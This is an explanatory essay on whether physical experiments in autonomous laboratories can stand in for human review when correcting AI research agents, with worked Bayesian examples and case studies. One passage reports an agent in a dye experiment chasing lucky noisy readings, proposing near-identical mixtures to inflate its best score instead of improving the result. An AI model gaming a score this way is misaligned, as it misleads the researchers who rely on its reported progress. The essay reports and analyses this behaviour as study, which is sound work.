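# Can automated experiments replace human review as a correction signal for AI?

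## How an autonomous laboratory works and what a correction signal is

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Chemists often call it a self-driving laboratory. Robots weigh, mix and heat samples, instruments measure them, and a program uses each reading to decide what to try next. The cycle is called a closed loop when no person makes decisions within it. The idea predates the current generation of AI. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a machine that tested hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, and Eve, a machine that searched for drug candidates.

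More recently, developers have handed some of these decisions to language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write code and operate software. An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, plans experiments and interprets results over many steps. It can make an error and base many later steps on it. Scientists have mostly relied on human review to catch such errors. Human review here means any check by a person on the design, data, interpretation, importance or acceptability of the work, before or after publication.

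In an autonomous laboratory, the results of physical experiments can also correct an AI agent. If the agent expects a reaction to work and it fails, the failure appears in the data whether or not anybody is watching. Researchers disagree about how much human review this can replace. Some think experiments can keep an agent's beliefs accurate without people checking its work, some think people must still judge the results, and others hope independent machine checks can replace human reviewers. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of how the experimental loop works.

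### One turn of the loop

An autonomous laboratory might look for new battery materials. People give it a target, an oxide that calculations predict to be stable but that nobody has reported making. The agent chooses the starting powders, their proportions, and the heating temperature and time, say 800 °C for six hours. A robot weighs and mixes the powders and puts them in a furnace. Once the product has cooled and been ground, another robot carries it to an X-ray diffractometer. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so the pattern of peaks helps identify a compound, though the pattern isn't always unique.

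Software then compares the measured peaks with the patterns of the target compound, the starting powders and the likely by-products, and estimates that the compound makes up 30% of the sample. That 30% is the score, the measured number that the loop uses in place of the target quantity. The target quantity is what the experimenters want to know, in this case whether the laboratory has made the compound and how pure it is. The agent updates its estimate of how temperature affects the reaction and picks 900 °C, and the robots start again. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes Berkeley's A-Lab going through much the same steps overnight.

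King breaks the cycle into seven similar steps and treats every link between them as a possible point of failure. For example, a robot can receive the right command but drop the crucible, or a statistical analysis can be mathematically correct but address the wrong question.

### What a result does to the agent's beliefs

Write *a* for the experiment, here the recipe, and *w* for the unknown state of the world, here whatever determines how these powders react. The reading *y* is then

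y = f(a, w) + noise

where f(a, w) is the reading that recipe *a* would give in world *w* if the instrument had no random error. The agent does not know *w*. It holds a probability p(w) for each candidate, and after each reading it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | a, y) = p(y | a, w) × p(w) / p(y | a)

Each hypothesis about the world becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted the reading. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) uses the same setup, in which nobody observes the true mechanism directly and the agent assigns a probability to each possible one.

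This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that its target compound forms at 900 °C and assigns the other 20% to the compound decomposing at that temperature. The diffractometer should show strong target peaks nine times in ten if the compound forms, and one time in ten if it decomposes. The robots run the recipe and no strong peaks appear. Without a reviewer, the agent lowers its confidence from 80% to 31%, and then to about 5% after a second failure.

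The calculation helps only if the agent uses the right value of *f*. Suppose the compound decomposes and its products have peaks at the same angles as the target. Strong peaks now appear nine times in ten whether or not the compound decomposes, so they carry no information about which happened. An agent that accounted for the overlap would stay at 80% however often it repeated the run. An agent that still used "one time in ten" for decomposition would become more wrong with each strong pattern, even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly. The first would raise the probability it assigns to the false account to 97%, and the second would raise it to 99.7%.

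### Choosing the next experiment

Few laboratories write down a probability for every possible mechanism. The usual shortcut is Bayesian optimisation, which Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, describe as the algorithm of choice for many optimisation tasks in chemistry, where experiments are expensive and data are few. It has two parts. A statistical model of past results, the surrogate, predicts the score of any untried recipe and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar scores, so that its uncertainty is small near the recipes already on record and grows with distance from them. An acquisition function then turns these predictions into a choice. One popular version is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, counting any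 disappointment as zero:

EI(a) = E[max(0, y(a) − best score so far)]

Suppose the best purity so far is 60%. The surrogate model predicts 62% for one recipe, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 55% for another, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for the first recipe and 3.8 for the second, so the laboratory tries the second. The formula balances exploiting (testing where the model already predicts good scores) against exploring (testing where its predictions are uncertain).

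A language-model agent instead reads the past results as text, reasons about them, may write code to fit a curve, and proposes the next experiment. It can draw on a good deal of chemistry from its training, and it can switch to another kind of model partway through. But it does not usually keep an explicit p(w). *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about planners that carry their history in the prompt and perform no Bayesian update on it. As a result, nothing in the procedure forces a measurement to change the agent's next choice of experiment.

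Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, ran both kinds of planner on the same robot. The robot had a simple task. It mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, 250 microlitres in all, to match how strongly a target mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. Each campaign made and measured 48 mixtures in about four hours without human intervention. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures and chose the other 36 with a variant of expected improvement. It matched one target, within the instrument's stated error, at mixture 21 and another at mixture 34, and never matched the third. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 needed 10, 23 and 11 mixtures to match the three targets.

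Each planner ran only once per target, so this is weak evidence that agents search better. Part of the gap also comes from the warm-up of 12 random mixtures, which was longer than the agent's entire search for two of the targets. The experiment does show that either planner can run a physical loop unattended, at least on a problem this small.

Laboratories can also combine an agent with a Bayesian optimiser. Möller and colleagues built an agent that sets up an optimisation campaign, leaves the repetitive choices to the optimiser, and steps in when progress requires interpretation. In a campaign on the angle at which droplets meet a surface, the agent found and corrected a measurement failure partway through.

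### Three conditions on a correction signal

A correction signal is information that reliably differs when the agent is wrong, so that the agent or someone else can use it to correct the error. An instrument reading qualifies only if three conditions hold.

First, the result must differ when the agent is wrong. In the notation above, p(y | a, w) must not be the same for the true *w* as for the one the agent believes in. The dye experiment contains a small failure of this kind. The instrument recorded only three wavelengths, and two liquids can give the same readings at all three while absorbing differently at others. Qin and colleagues point out that, for one target, the two planners ended with mixtures that had similar readings but visibly different colours. At most one of them can have matched the target's colour, so an agent that took its reading as proof of a match would have been wrong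 in at least one case. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the error.

A better experiment can sometimes distinguish a true result from a false one that looks the same. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on a robotic biology laboratory at Google, describes a screen involving the protein myoglobin in which the agent judged that it had found a better molecule. A control, a comparison run that separates real effects from spurious ones, showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

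The agent must also be unable to control the reading except by changing the world. This rules out tampering with the data file, as well as less obvious methods, one of which Claude Opus 5 found in the dye experiment. Qin and colleagues tracked the best reading so far in each campaign. Once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was noise, it kept proposing near-identical mixtures in the hope of a lucky reading. For one target, it ran simulations to work out how best to sample for luck, though they did not lower the error in that campaign. If noise follows a normal curve, the best of ten readings of one unchanged liquid will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the true value. An improvement obtained this way is not evidence that the liquid is better. Averaging the repeated readings would have prevented such gains.

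In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call autonomy "verifiable" only if evidence from outside the model's own account can establish whether the model succeeded, whether it followed the rules and what side effects it had.

Finally, the agent must act on the result. In Bayesian optimisation this is nearly automatic, since each reading is fed into the surrogate, but a language model may not use the results it receives. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by giving agents false feedback. The agents chose 128 genes per round, for five rounds, in search of genes whose loss produces a certain effect in cells, and received results recorded in earlier experiments. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene came back with another gene's outcome. This made almost no difference.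 With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the agent found on average 59.4 effective genes with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones in one dataset, and 78.8 and 79.4 in another. It was choosing genes almost entirely from what it had learned in training.

Those models are now old. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, report that later studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether language models adapt to feedback. To address this, they trained a separate model on 1,349 past gene screens and rewarded it for using results as they came in. In one example, the model's fourth batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits with the earlier outcomes and 7 without them.

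The dye experiment also bears on this question. Qin and colleagues labelled the inputs *x* and the outputs *y* and did not tell Claude Opus 5 that it was mixing colours. It could not rely on knowledge of chemistry, so it must have found the targets through the readings. In a search among thousands of well-studied genes, prior opinion has much more room to override the data, and whether it does seems to be an open question. Shuffling recorded results is an easy test that anyone could run before putting a language model in charge of a laboratory.

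### Five jobs of human review

Human reviewers do five jobs, including noticing when a prediction fails, and an experiment might take over some of these jobs but not others. A campaign at the University of Toronto gives an example of each job. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent operate a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its molecules by mass, to find out which of six oxidants best turns a simple compound, *p*-toluidine, into a dye. They used a plate with 28 small wells, 24 for reactions and four for controls.

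| Job | What the reviewer asks | Who did it in Liu and colleagues' campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the design | Can this experiment answer the question, and does it have the right controls? | The agent proposed the screen; experimental chemists reviewed it |
| Checking that the measurement is valid | Did the instrument measure what the agent takes it to have measured? | The agent flagged two wells as failed sample transfers; chemists confirmed its failure assignments |
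| Checking the inference | Does the conclusion follow from the data? | Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye; a reference sample of the dye gave the same signals |
| Judging novelty and importance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The researchers, who had picked a known reaction as a test case |
| Deciding whether to do the work at all | Is it safe, permissible and worth the cost? | A researcher approved limits on the campaign and then switched the agent's access on |

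The agent did a fair amount of reviewing itself. In the weakest wells, the isotope ratios did not fit the dye, which suggested an impurity, so the agent reported those yields as upper limits. Arguably the most convincing check on the dye's identity was running the reference sample, which is itself an experiment.

The equation y = f(a, w) + noise helps to sort the jobs by whether a physical result could bear on them. Checking the design means asking whether experiment *a* can distinguish the candidate worlds. Checking the measurement means asking whether *f* is what the agent thinks it is, and checking the inference means asking whether the agent updated correctly. A physical result could in principle bear on all three. Novelty depends on what other people have already found, while importance and permission depend on what people value, and the equation has no term for either. Li makes a similar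 distinction. A successful run in a self-driving laboratory supports the claim that the system made or optimised its targets under stated criteria, but it does not automatically support a claim of novelty or of a general mechanism.

### Degrees of autonomy

The work left for people depends on what a laboratory automates. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) distinguishes between running experiments, choosing them, and forming hypotheses.

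Automated handling was commercially available by 2026. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, receive a cost estimate and have robots run it, according to Scientific American. The customer decides what to run next, but an AI model can also fill this role, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in an experiment on protein synthesis.

Laboratories that also choose their experiments existed in many fields by then, including catalysis, drug discovery and protein engineering, but each worked within narrow limits. King calls this stage closed-loop autonomy, in which the system selects, runs and analyses experiments after people have fixed the question and the set of options. Liu and colleagues go further and say that a human is still needed in every iteration to get from the analysis to the next design. That is too strong for a laboratory with a simple numerical score,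 such as the dye robot, but it is fair for much chemistry, where somebody has to interpret the data before choosing the next experiment.

*Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes another limit, which is that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures for which engineers built them. It proposes a system that designs and configures its own set-up. In the project's trial, a synthesis of light-emitting nanocrystals, researchers set the goals and approved the plans (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, *Self-Building Labs*, project website). People also step in when a laboratory breaks down. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists misaligned robots and faulty software among the usual causes, and proposes that human operators steer the robot arm out of trouble by remote control.

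Laboratories that also form hypotheses were the rarest. Adam did so years ago for yeast genes, by writing competing hypotheses in logic and choosing experiments to distinguish between them. Many recent agents propose hypotheses far more freely, but leave some or all of the physical work to people. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* lists 65 systems that take some initiative in proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or analysing data, and finds that those in chemistry and materials science close the loop on real hardware most fully. King judged in August 2026 that no system yet matched the breadth and open-endedness of a first-rate human scientist, and that existing systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important.

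A laboratory need not automate these tasks in order. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that CAMEO, a system that chooses X-ray measurements, worked on samples that had already been made, so it automated the choice of measurements but not the synthesis. This may be one reason published scales of autonomy disagree. Wu and colleagues put the A-Lab at level four of five, while *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at the top of its own scale, as free of human supervision.

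A ratio might be more informative than a level. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the number of decisions that a person must approve by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The ratio for that stretch would be close to zero. But counting only approvals inside the loop would miss that chemists reviewed the design before the campaign began and checked the identity of the dye from its results.

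## The case that experiments can replace reviewers

Supporters of this position claim that an AI agent will correct its own beliefs if it keeps testing them against physical results. If they are right, much of the checking that people now do becomes unnecessary, though they seldom discuss peer review directly.

### Who holds this view

Periodic Labs launched in 2025 to build AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to use. Its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), argued that intelligence alone does not produce new knowledge, because ideas must also prove consistent with reality. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, co-founder Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, called experiment the "ground truth", and co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk said that measured properties give a signal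 that is "hard to hack". The company's lead investor, a16z, goes further in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, claiming that anyone who predicts a material's properties and then makes the material will "know definitively" whether the prediction was right.

Lila Sciences runs automated laboratories in biology, chemistry and materials science. On its web page *LILA’s ADVANCED AI*, the company calls them "the world's largest verifier for science". A verifier checks answers automatically. Jason Kelly, chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*. He thinks GPT-5 did well in Ginkgo's laboratory mainly because it could run experiments, and only secondarily because it was clever.

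All three companies profit if this view is right. Periodic had raised $300 million by the time of the interview, Lila seeks partners for its platform, and Ginkgo sells robots and experiments. Its experiments start at $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Academic scientists share some of the premises. King, who led the work on Adam and Eve, writes that "nature is honest", meaning that it does not try to deceive the scientist. King wants experiments, rather than plausible-sounding arguments, to determine the quality of a hypothesis. But King's design for an AI scientist also includes critics and independent verification agents, and King wants other laboratories to reproduce the results. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs Berkeley's A-Lab, told Scientific American that a central question there is whether one can "build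 an AI that acts like a scientist". People still set the A-Lab's direction of inquiry. Neither scientist, then, holds that experiments are enough by themselves.

### Why physical results might be enough

An agent can win over a reviewer with a well-written argument for its recipe, but the argument does not change what the furnace produces. According to Fedus, ChatGPT's developers first used human approval as the standard, training it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. This taught it to be a friendly assistant, but the training signal could not separate correct mathematics from incorrect, and early versions were weak at mathematics.

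Human reviewers can also reject good ideas. In July 2026, two of Lila's leaders described such a case in Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. The company's model was proposing electrocatalysts (materials that speed up reactions driven by electricity) without platinum-group metals. An expert with some 40 papers in the field called its suggestions stupid, but they became the best performers the company had made. If the expert had held a veto, nobody would have tested them. We can't tell from one success how many of the suggestions that looked stupid really were, though an experiment could settle that too.

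This argument assumes that the verdict doesn't depend on how the agent describes the sample. King's point about nature is true, but it doesn't extend to the agent, which may write the analysis code and choose which runs to report. If a second language model then judges from the agent's summary whether the experiment succeeded, persuasive prose can again influence the verdict.

Experiments also add information missing from the agent's training text. Fedus gives the example of a Periodic engineer who looked up a physical property and found published values that differed by many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. If the values ranged from 1 to 10,000, a single measurement of 100, accurate to within a factor of two, would narrow the range to between 50 and 200, about 15% of the original on a logarithmic scale. Fedus adds that scientists rarely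 publish negative results, so a model trained on papers has few examples of failed experiments.

*Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, thinks AI developers have largely exhausted the text of the internet and that experiments can supply new data "verified through physical reality". Beam put the company's output at trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, compared with about 15 trillion for the whole internet. But Lila also counts its model's hypotheses, designs and interpretations as sources of tokens, so the total is a poor measure of how much information came from instruments.

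Fedus's example has a further difficulty, because the conflicting values in the literature presumably came from physical measurements too. A new measurement resolves the conflict only if it is more trustworthy than the earlier ones, for instance because the laboratory controlled the purity of its samples better. The argument from new information therefore depends on how good the laboratory's measurements are, not just on the fact that they are physical.

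Automated laboratories can also produce more results than any group of reviewers could comment on. The A-Lab repeats its cycle at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. Kelly points out that laboratories working on the same disease now exchange conclusions only every year or two, through papers that leave out most of the experiments. Kelly would instead have 100 AI scientists use one robotic laboratory, each with its own hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease, and share all their raw data every day. One agent's failed experiment might then correct another agent's belief.

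Large numbers also help with noise. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives this as a reason for running more than 36,000 reactions with Ginkgo in the project that cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The benefit has a limit, however. If each reading has random error with standard deviation σ and a constant bias *b*, the average of *n* readings has

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

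If purity readings have a random error of σ = 10 percentage points and share a bias of b = 5 points, the typical error of their average is 11.2 points after one reading, 5.1 after 100 and 5.0 after 10,000. The argument from volume therefore holds only for errors that average out.

The companies disagree about how much the volume of experiments can achieve. Kelly thinks AI scientists could outperform human ones despite being less intelligent, because they would get about ten times as much data per dollar. Beam told Scientific American that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are "intelligence-limited", and that brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. These views are compatible if the question is only whether an agent's beliefs are accurate, since an agent could be right about thousands of reactions without ever thinking of the idea that connects them.

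Finally, a false belief tends to produce bad results in later experiments. If an agent wrongly concludes that its oxide forms at 900 °C and then builds batteries from the powder, the batteries should perform badly. Cubuk says that the first results of an investigation are probably wrong, for people as well as for AI, and that scientists make discoveries by trying again. If each later experiment has a 20% chance of exposing the error, the chance that it remains undetected after *k* experiments is 0.8 to the power *k*, or about 11% after ten.

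That calculation assumes that the later experiments depend on the belief and don't all share the same fault. If they do, the 20% may be zero. The agent also has to trace the failure to its cause. When a battery performs badly, the agent could blame the powder, the assembly or a robot error, and it will keep the false belief if it blames the robot. King says more autonomous systems will need to be able to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment.

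### Experimental outcomes as a training reward

In the loops described so far, a result changes the agent's hypotheses about the current problem. Periodic and Lila also want to use results to change the language model itself, so that it does better on the next problem. They would do this through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers already use it for mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. Fedus, who sums up the idea as "Nature is our RL environment", proposes to replace the software with a laboratory.

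One round might go as follows.

1. The model receives a task, such as making a particular oxide, and proposes four recipes.
2. Robots carry out all four, and an instrument measures the purity of each product. The purities, say 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, are the rewards.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average, which is 40%. It then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the fourth recipe becomes more probable and the first two less probable. The third was average, so it has no direct effect.
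4. The program repeats this over many tasks. If it works, the model picks up habits that carry over to compounds it has never tried.

In symbols, let θ stand for the numbers inside the model, π(a) for the probability that it proposes recipe *a*, r for the reward and r̄ for the average reward. A simple version of the rule is

change in θ ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log π(aᵢ)

Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(aᵢ) makes recipe *i* more probable. The bracket determines how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. The formula contains no human judgement, which explains its appeal to people who want to do without reviewers, though people still choose the tasks and decide what counts as a reward.

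Not every loop involving a language model works this way. Kelly said one could, in theory, teach a model from the results of the Ginkgo experiments. Edwards and colleagues' gene-screen model learned from experimental outcomes, but only recorded ones.

Reward training can replace a reviewer only if a high reward means a good result, because the training program has no other information about what people wanted. If the X-ray peaks of a by-product had inflated the fourth recipe's score, the program would have made the model more likely to propose recipes that yield the by-product, and the mistake could have spread to other tasks. In an ordinary loop, the same error would spoil only one campaign.

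Training also needs a great many rewards, and experiments are slow. Lila's job notice, *Research Scientist, Frontier Capabilities*, describes scientific feedback as "sparse and delayed" and the truth as expensive or contested. A computer model can stand in for the laboratory. *rbio1* describes a language model trained on the predictions of biological models, because laboratory experiments cost too much and cannot keep pace with computation. This supplies plenty of rewards, but they now come from another model, which can be wrong in the same way each time.

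In some intermediate cases, software evaluates physical data. In a talk on FindTube, an unnamed speaker describes training a model with reinforcement learning to identify the compounds present in an X-ray pattern. The patterns come from the speaker's laboratory, but the reward comes from refinement, a calculation that fits known crystal structures to the measured peaks. Most laboratories will depend on software in this way to some degree, since few instruments directly measure the quantity that people care about.

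### Adam and the yeast genes

The earliest success supporting this position is the robot scientist Adam, whose builders reported its main results in 2009. Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe yeast makes but have not traced to specific genes. Its software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the substances that cells make and consume. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam combined this model with a database and with searches for similar genetic sequences to propose which genes might encode the orphan enzymes.

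Adam tested each proposal by growing ordinary yeast alongside a strain that lacked the gene. It added metabolites connected with the enzyme and compared how the two strains responded. If the gene encoded the enzyme, the metabolites should affect the strains differently. The robot measured the cultures' cloudiness more than 6.6 million times, which gave 26,495 growth curves.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its data supported 18 of the hypotheses at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). Its builders then checked the conclusions by hand. In the literature they found strong existing evidence for six of the hypotheses, which Adam had treated as new because its database was incomplete. These six served as an accidental test of the method, and Adam's growth experiments had supported five of them but not the sixth (p = 0.14).

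The search also found a probable mistake. Adam's data strongly linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase (p < 0.0001), but BCY1's already known function could explain the difference in growth without any role for glutaminase. Repeating the growth experiment would only have strengthened the case for an explanation that was probably wrong. After the search, 12 new hypotheses with experimental support remained.

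Growth is indirect evidence, so the builders also tested one enzyme more directly. Adam had proposed three genes for it. The builders purified the protein that each gene encodes, mixed it with the enzyme's starting materials and measured the product. All three proteins catalysed the reaction, as Adam had concluded. This may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle, although the builders described Adam's discoveries overall as modest.

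Adam's record is good evidence that a loop can form true beliefs about a narrow subject without a person choosing each experiment. It is weaker evidence that the loop could have done without reviewers. Human checks changed the status of seven of the 20 hypotheses, because six were not new and one, about BCY1, was doubtful. A better database would have caught the six, and perhaps BCY1 as well, so a person may not have been essential. But more growth experiments would not have caught any of the seven. People had also done a good deal of work before the loop began. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* reports that two biologists there helped to construct the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic experimental format, including the growth conditions.

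### The mobile robotic chemist

*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) describes a simpler task. Researchers at the University of Liverpool had a robot move between the instruments in a laboratory to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. When light strikes a photocatalyst, it frees electrons and leaves positively charged "holes" behind. The team wanted a better hole scavenger, a substance added to fill the holes so that the free electrons can make hydrogen.

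According to ChemistryViews, the robot weighed out the catalyst, added the liquids, capped the vials, shone light on them and measured the hydrogen with a gas chromatograph. It first screened 30 candidate scavengers. The researchers then chose ten variables and let a Bayesian search algorithm decide which combinations to try. The robot performed 688 experiments in eight days, working for 172 of those 192 hours, and found mixtures six times as active as the initial ones. Its builder, Benjamin Burger, said in Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* that it makes far fewer mistakes than a human operator.

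This campaign is close to an ideal case for replacing reviewers with experiments. The researchers wanted hydrogen and the instrument measured hydrogen, so the score was very close to the target quantity. Having a reviewer check each of the 688 choices would probably have added little except delay. But the algorithm could only combine ingredients that people had listed, and it didn't have to explain why the best mixture worked. The campaign therefore supports using experiments to evaluate recipes within a fixed set of options, but it didn't test whether they can be used to evaluate explanations.

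### GPT-5 and the cloning protocol

A language model can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of this with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. GPT-5 had to improve a standard method of molecular cloning. In this method, biologists join a gene to a ring of DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copy it. The score was the number of bacterial colonies from a fixed amount of DNA.

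GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions per round, and human scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and uploaded the data. The scientists also put the best results into the next round's prompt, which otherwise followed a fixed form, so the model received almost no scientific advice. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives the same account of who did what.

After five rounds and 44 reactions, the best new way of joining the DNA was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one. It used two proteins, RecA and gp32, that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had combined in a working laboratory method. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best of these improved efficiency 36-fold. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold gain, which the researchers confirmed in three repeat experiments.

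Repeated correction accounts for only a 2.6-fold gain out of the 79-fold total. Most of the improvement came from the second step, for which GPT-5 made all 13 proposals in a single round, before it had seen any results for that step. The results of that round show that GPT-5 had good ideas and that experiments could pick out the best one.

The five rounds also show how a loop can build on an error. The scientists ran each reaction in the initial screens only once. When they retested the top eight reactions from the first step, many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI thinks that one family of reactions occasionally gave a very high count by luck, and that a single lucky result could carry the whole family into later rounds. Among 44 equally good reactions, the top reading would average about 2.2 standard deviations too high, for the same reason as in the dye experiment. Later experiments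 did not expose the error until people decided to repeat the earlier ones. But the repeats were also experiments, and a program could have scheduled them, so the error counts against this loop more than against relying on experiments.

People also tested GPT-5's explanation. They ran the new reaction without RecA and without either protein, and it did worse both times. In another comparison, each protein on its own made the reaction less efficient than the standard method. These results support the claim that the two proteins work together, but they don't establish every step of the mechanism that OpenAI proposes.

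Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, then built a robot to do the bench work and compared it with people on the best protocol from the first round. The protocol beat the standard method by a factor of 2.39 when people ran it and 2.13 when the robot did, but the robot's colony counts were about ten times lower overall. An agent that compared the robot's raw count for the new protocol with a person's count for the old one would have concluded the new protocol was about four times worse. The researchers avoided this error by running the standard method alongside the new protocol each time.

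Newer projects have also divided the work between people and machines. Lila told Latent Space in July 2026 that it had taken six months to go from nothing to results in non-human primates for a treatment that reprograms immune cells inside the body. Its laboratories still use people for tasks that are not worth automating. The dye robot needed no people during its runs, but its task was far simpler.

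## The case that people must still judge the results

Scientists who take this position usually accept that experiments correct many of an agent's errors, but they don't think experiments can do all of a reviewer's job. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do most of the exploring and optimising while people remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. Their survey appeared in December 2026, so their view takes recent, stronger systems into account. The case for keeping human judgement rests partly on how scientists interpret results and partly on questions that no result could answer.

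### Which assumption failed?

The Suzuki reaction, which drug chemists use routinely, joins two ring-shaped carbon fragments. It normally needs a metal catalyst, usually palladium. In 2003 the chemists Leadbeater and Marco reported a version that worked without one. An instrument that could detect palladium down to 100 parts per billion had found none in the mixture. In 2005 Leadbeater and other colleagues reported that a more sensitive test had found 20 to 50 parts per billion in one of the ingredients, the sodium carbonate solution. Slides by the Denmark Group (2024), chemists at the University of Illinois, list only 0.21 parts per billion for ultrapure sodium carbonate.

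Before the first experiment, a chemist would have held two beliefs:

- H: the reaction needs a metal catalyst.
- A: the flask contains no metal.

If all the beliefs were true, no product would form. Product formed, so at least one belief was false, but the result does not show which.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point more generally in the early twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. Every prediction also depends on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a living patient from symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. He thought the difficulty was special to physics, but later philosophers have tended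 to extend it to every science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

Bayes' rule divides the blame for a failed prediction according to how confident the agent was in each assumption beforehand, so the difficulty remains. Two agents can apply the rule correctly to the same result and reach very different conclusions. Suppose both are 95% sure that a reaction needs a metal, and that product will form if and only if this is false or the flask is contaminated. If product forms, an agent that was 90% sure the flask was clean will put the chance that the reaction needs no metal at 34%. An agent that was 99.9% sure, perhaps because it read "none detected" as "none present", will put it at 98%.

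Chemists met the problem again in 2021. In January, *Amine might end palladium's reign over classic cross coupling reaction* (Krämer, 2021) reported that a simple organic molecule could apparently catalyse the Suzuki reaction. *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis* (Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues, 2021) reinvestigated the claim, with several academic and industrial laboratories taking part. The team's preprint, *Amine-Catalysed Suzuki–Miyaura-Type Coupling*, attributes the activity to palladium compounds that easily remain in the amine after purification. In December, the journal retracted the paper that had made the claim.

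By then another group had used the reaction to make polymers. Liu, Jin and Tan (2021) withdrew that work too, in *Retraction*, because it had relied on the same mechanism. This weakens the argument that later experiments will reveal a false belief. The polymers formed anyway, presumably because palladium was present there as well, so a laboratory that wanted only the polymers might never have noticed the error.

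Duhem did not think any rule could determine which assumption a scientist should give up. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers attributed this to an unknown planet and discovered Neptune. When Mercury's motion also differed from the predictions, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Duhem left such choices to the "good sense" of scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers this little help, since the same sensible strategy worked once and failed once. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that vanity can distort it.

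### The experimenter's regress

A better instrument could settle the matter, as it did with the sodium carbonate, but the sociologist Harry Collins thinks relying on one can be circular. He calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Scientists consider an instrument good if it gives correct results. But if they don't yet know the correct result, they need a good instrument to find it.

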